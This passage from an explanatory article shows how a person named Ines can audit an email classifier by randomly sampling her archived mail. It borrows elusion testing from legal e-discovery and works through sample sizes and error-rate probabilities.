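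Whether Ines discovers an error also depends on the sender. A colleague will ask why she hasn't replied, but the sender of an automated recall notice may never follow up.

Even when people review a prediction, they may not correct it. In the first round of labelling for Lucca's study, the owner saw proposed labels and kept 110 of the 115 message types. Many of those proposals were probably right, but Lucca acknowledges that seeing them may have influenced the owner.

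### Checking archived mail at random

Lawyers have a similar problem when they search large collections of documents for evidence. They use elusion testing, which means reviewing a random sample of the documents that the search discarded. The law firm Sidley describes a patent case in which an agreed order required the plaintiff to do this after a dispute over missing emails. In an example from ACEDS's *There is no one size fits all sample size appropriate for TAR*, reviewers find three relevant documents in a sample of 1,078, which implies that 100,000 discarded documents include between 60 and 810 relevant ones.

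Ines can do the same with her archive. To be 95% confident that less than 2% of her archived emails are important, she has to check 149 without finding an error, since 0.98^149 is just under 5%. If she wants to allow for an error or two, she needs more:

| Errors allowed | Archived emails to check |
|---|---|
| 0 | 149 |
| 1 | 236 |
| 2 | 313 |

She should choose a row before she starts, because moving to the next row after finding an error would make the test too lenient. The first row is also hard to pass, because even if only 1% of her archived emails are important, a sample of 149 has a 78% chance of containing at least one.

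If she checked five random archived emails a day, she would finish in 30 days and spend about 25 minutes in total, at ten seconds per email. But if the classifier archives 32 emails a day, at a 2% error rate it would hide four or five important ones every week. To show that the rate is below 0.5%, she would need 598 checks without an error, which would take about four months at the same pace.

Ines has to draw the emails she checks from the archive, because she reads her inbox anyway. If she instead drew 149 emails from all her unflagged mail, only about 95 would be archived. Finding no errors among those 95 would show only that less than 3.1% of her archived emails are important.

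Ines may still want to include some emails from her inbox in the sample. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* warns that sampling only the discarded documents can overestimate recall. She would make this mistake if she counted every email in her inbox as important. With inbox emails in the sample, the program can also hide how it classified each email until she has labelled it, so that the prediction doesn't influence her.

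If one archived email in 1,000 is a recall notice, 149 random checks have only a 14% chance of including one, so she should also search the archive for the rare kinds of email she can think of. If she changes a description after finding an error, she must restart the count, because the earlier checks tested the old version. She can still save the emails she has already labeled and use them to test the next clause.
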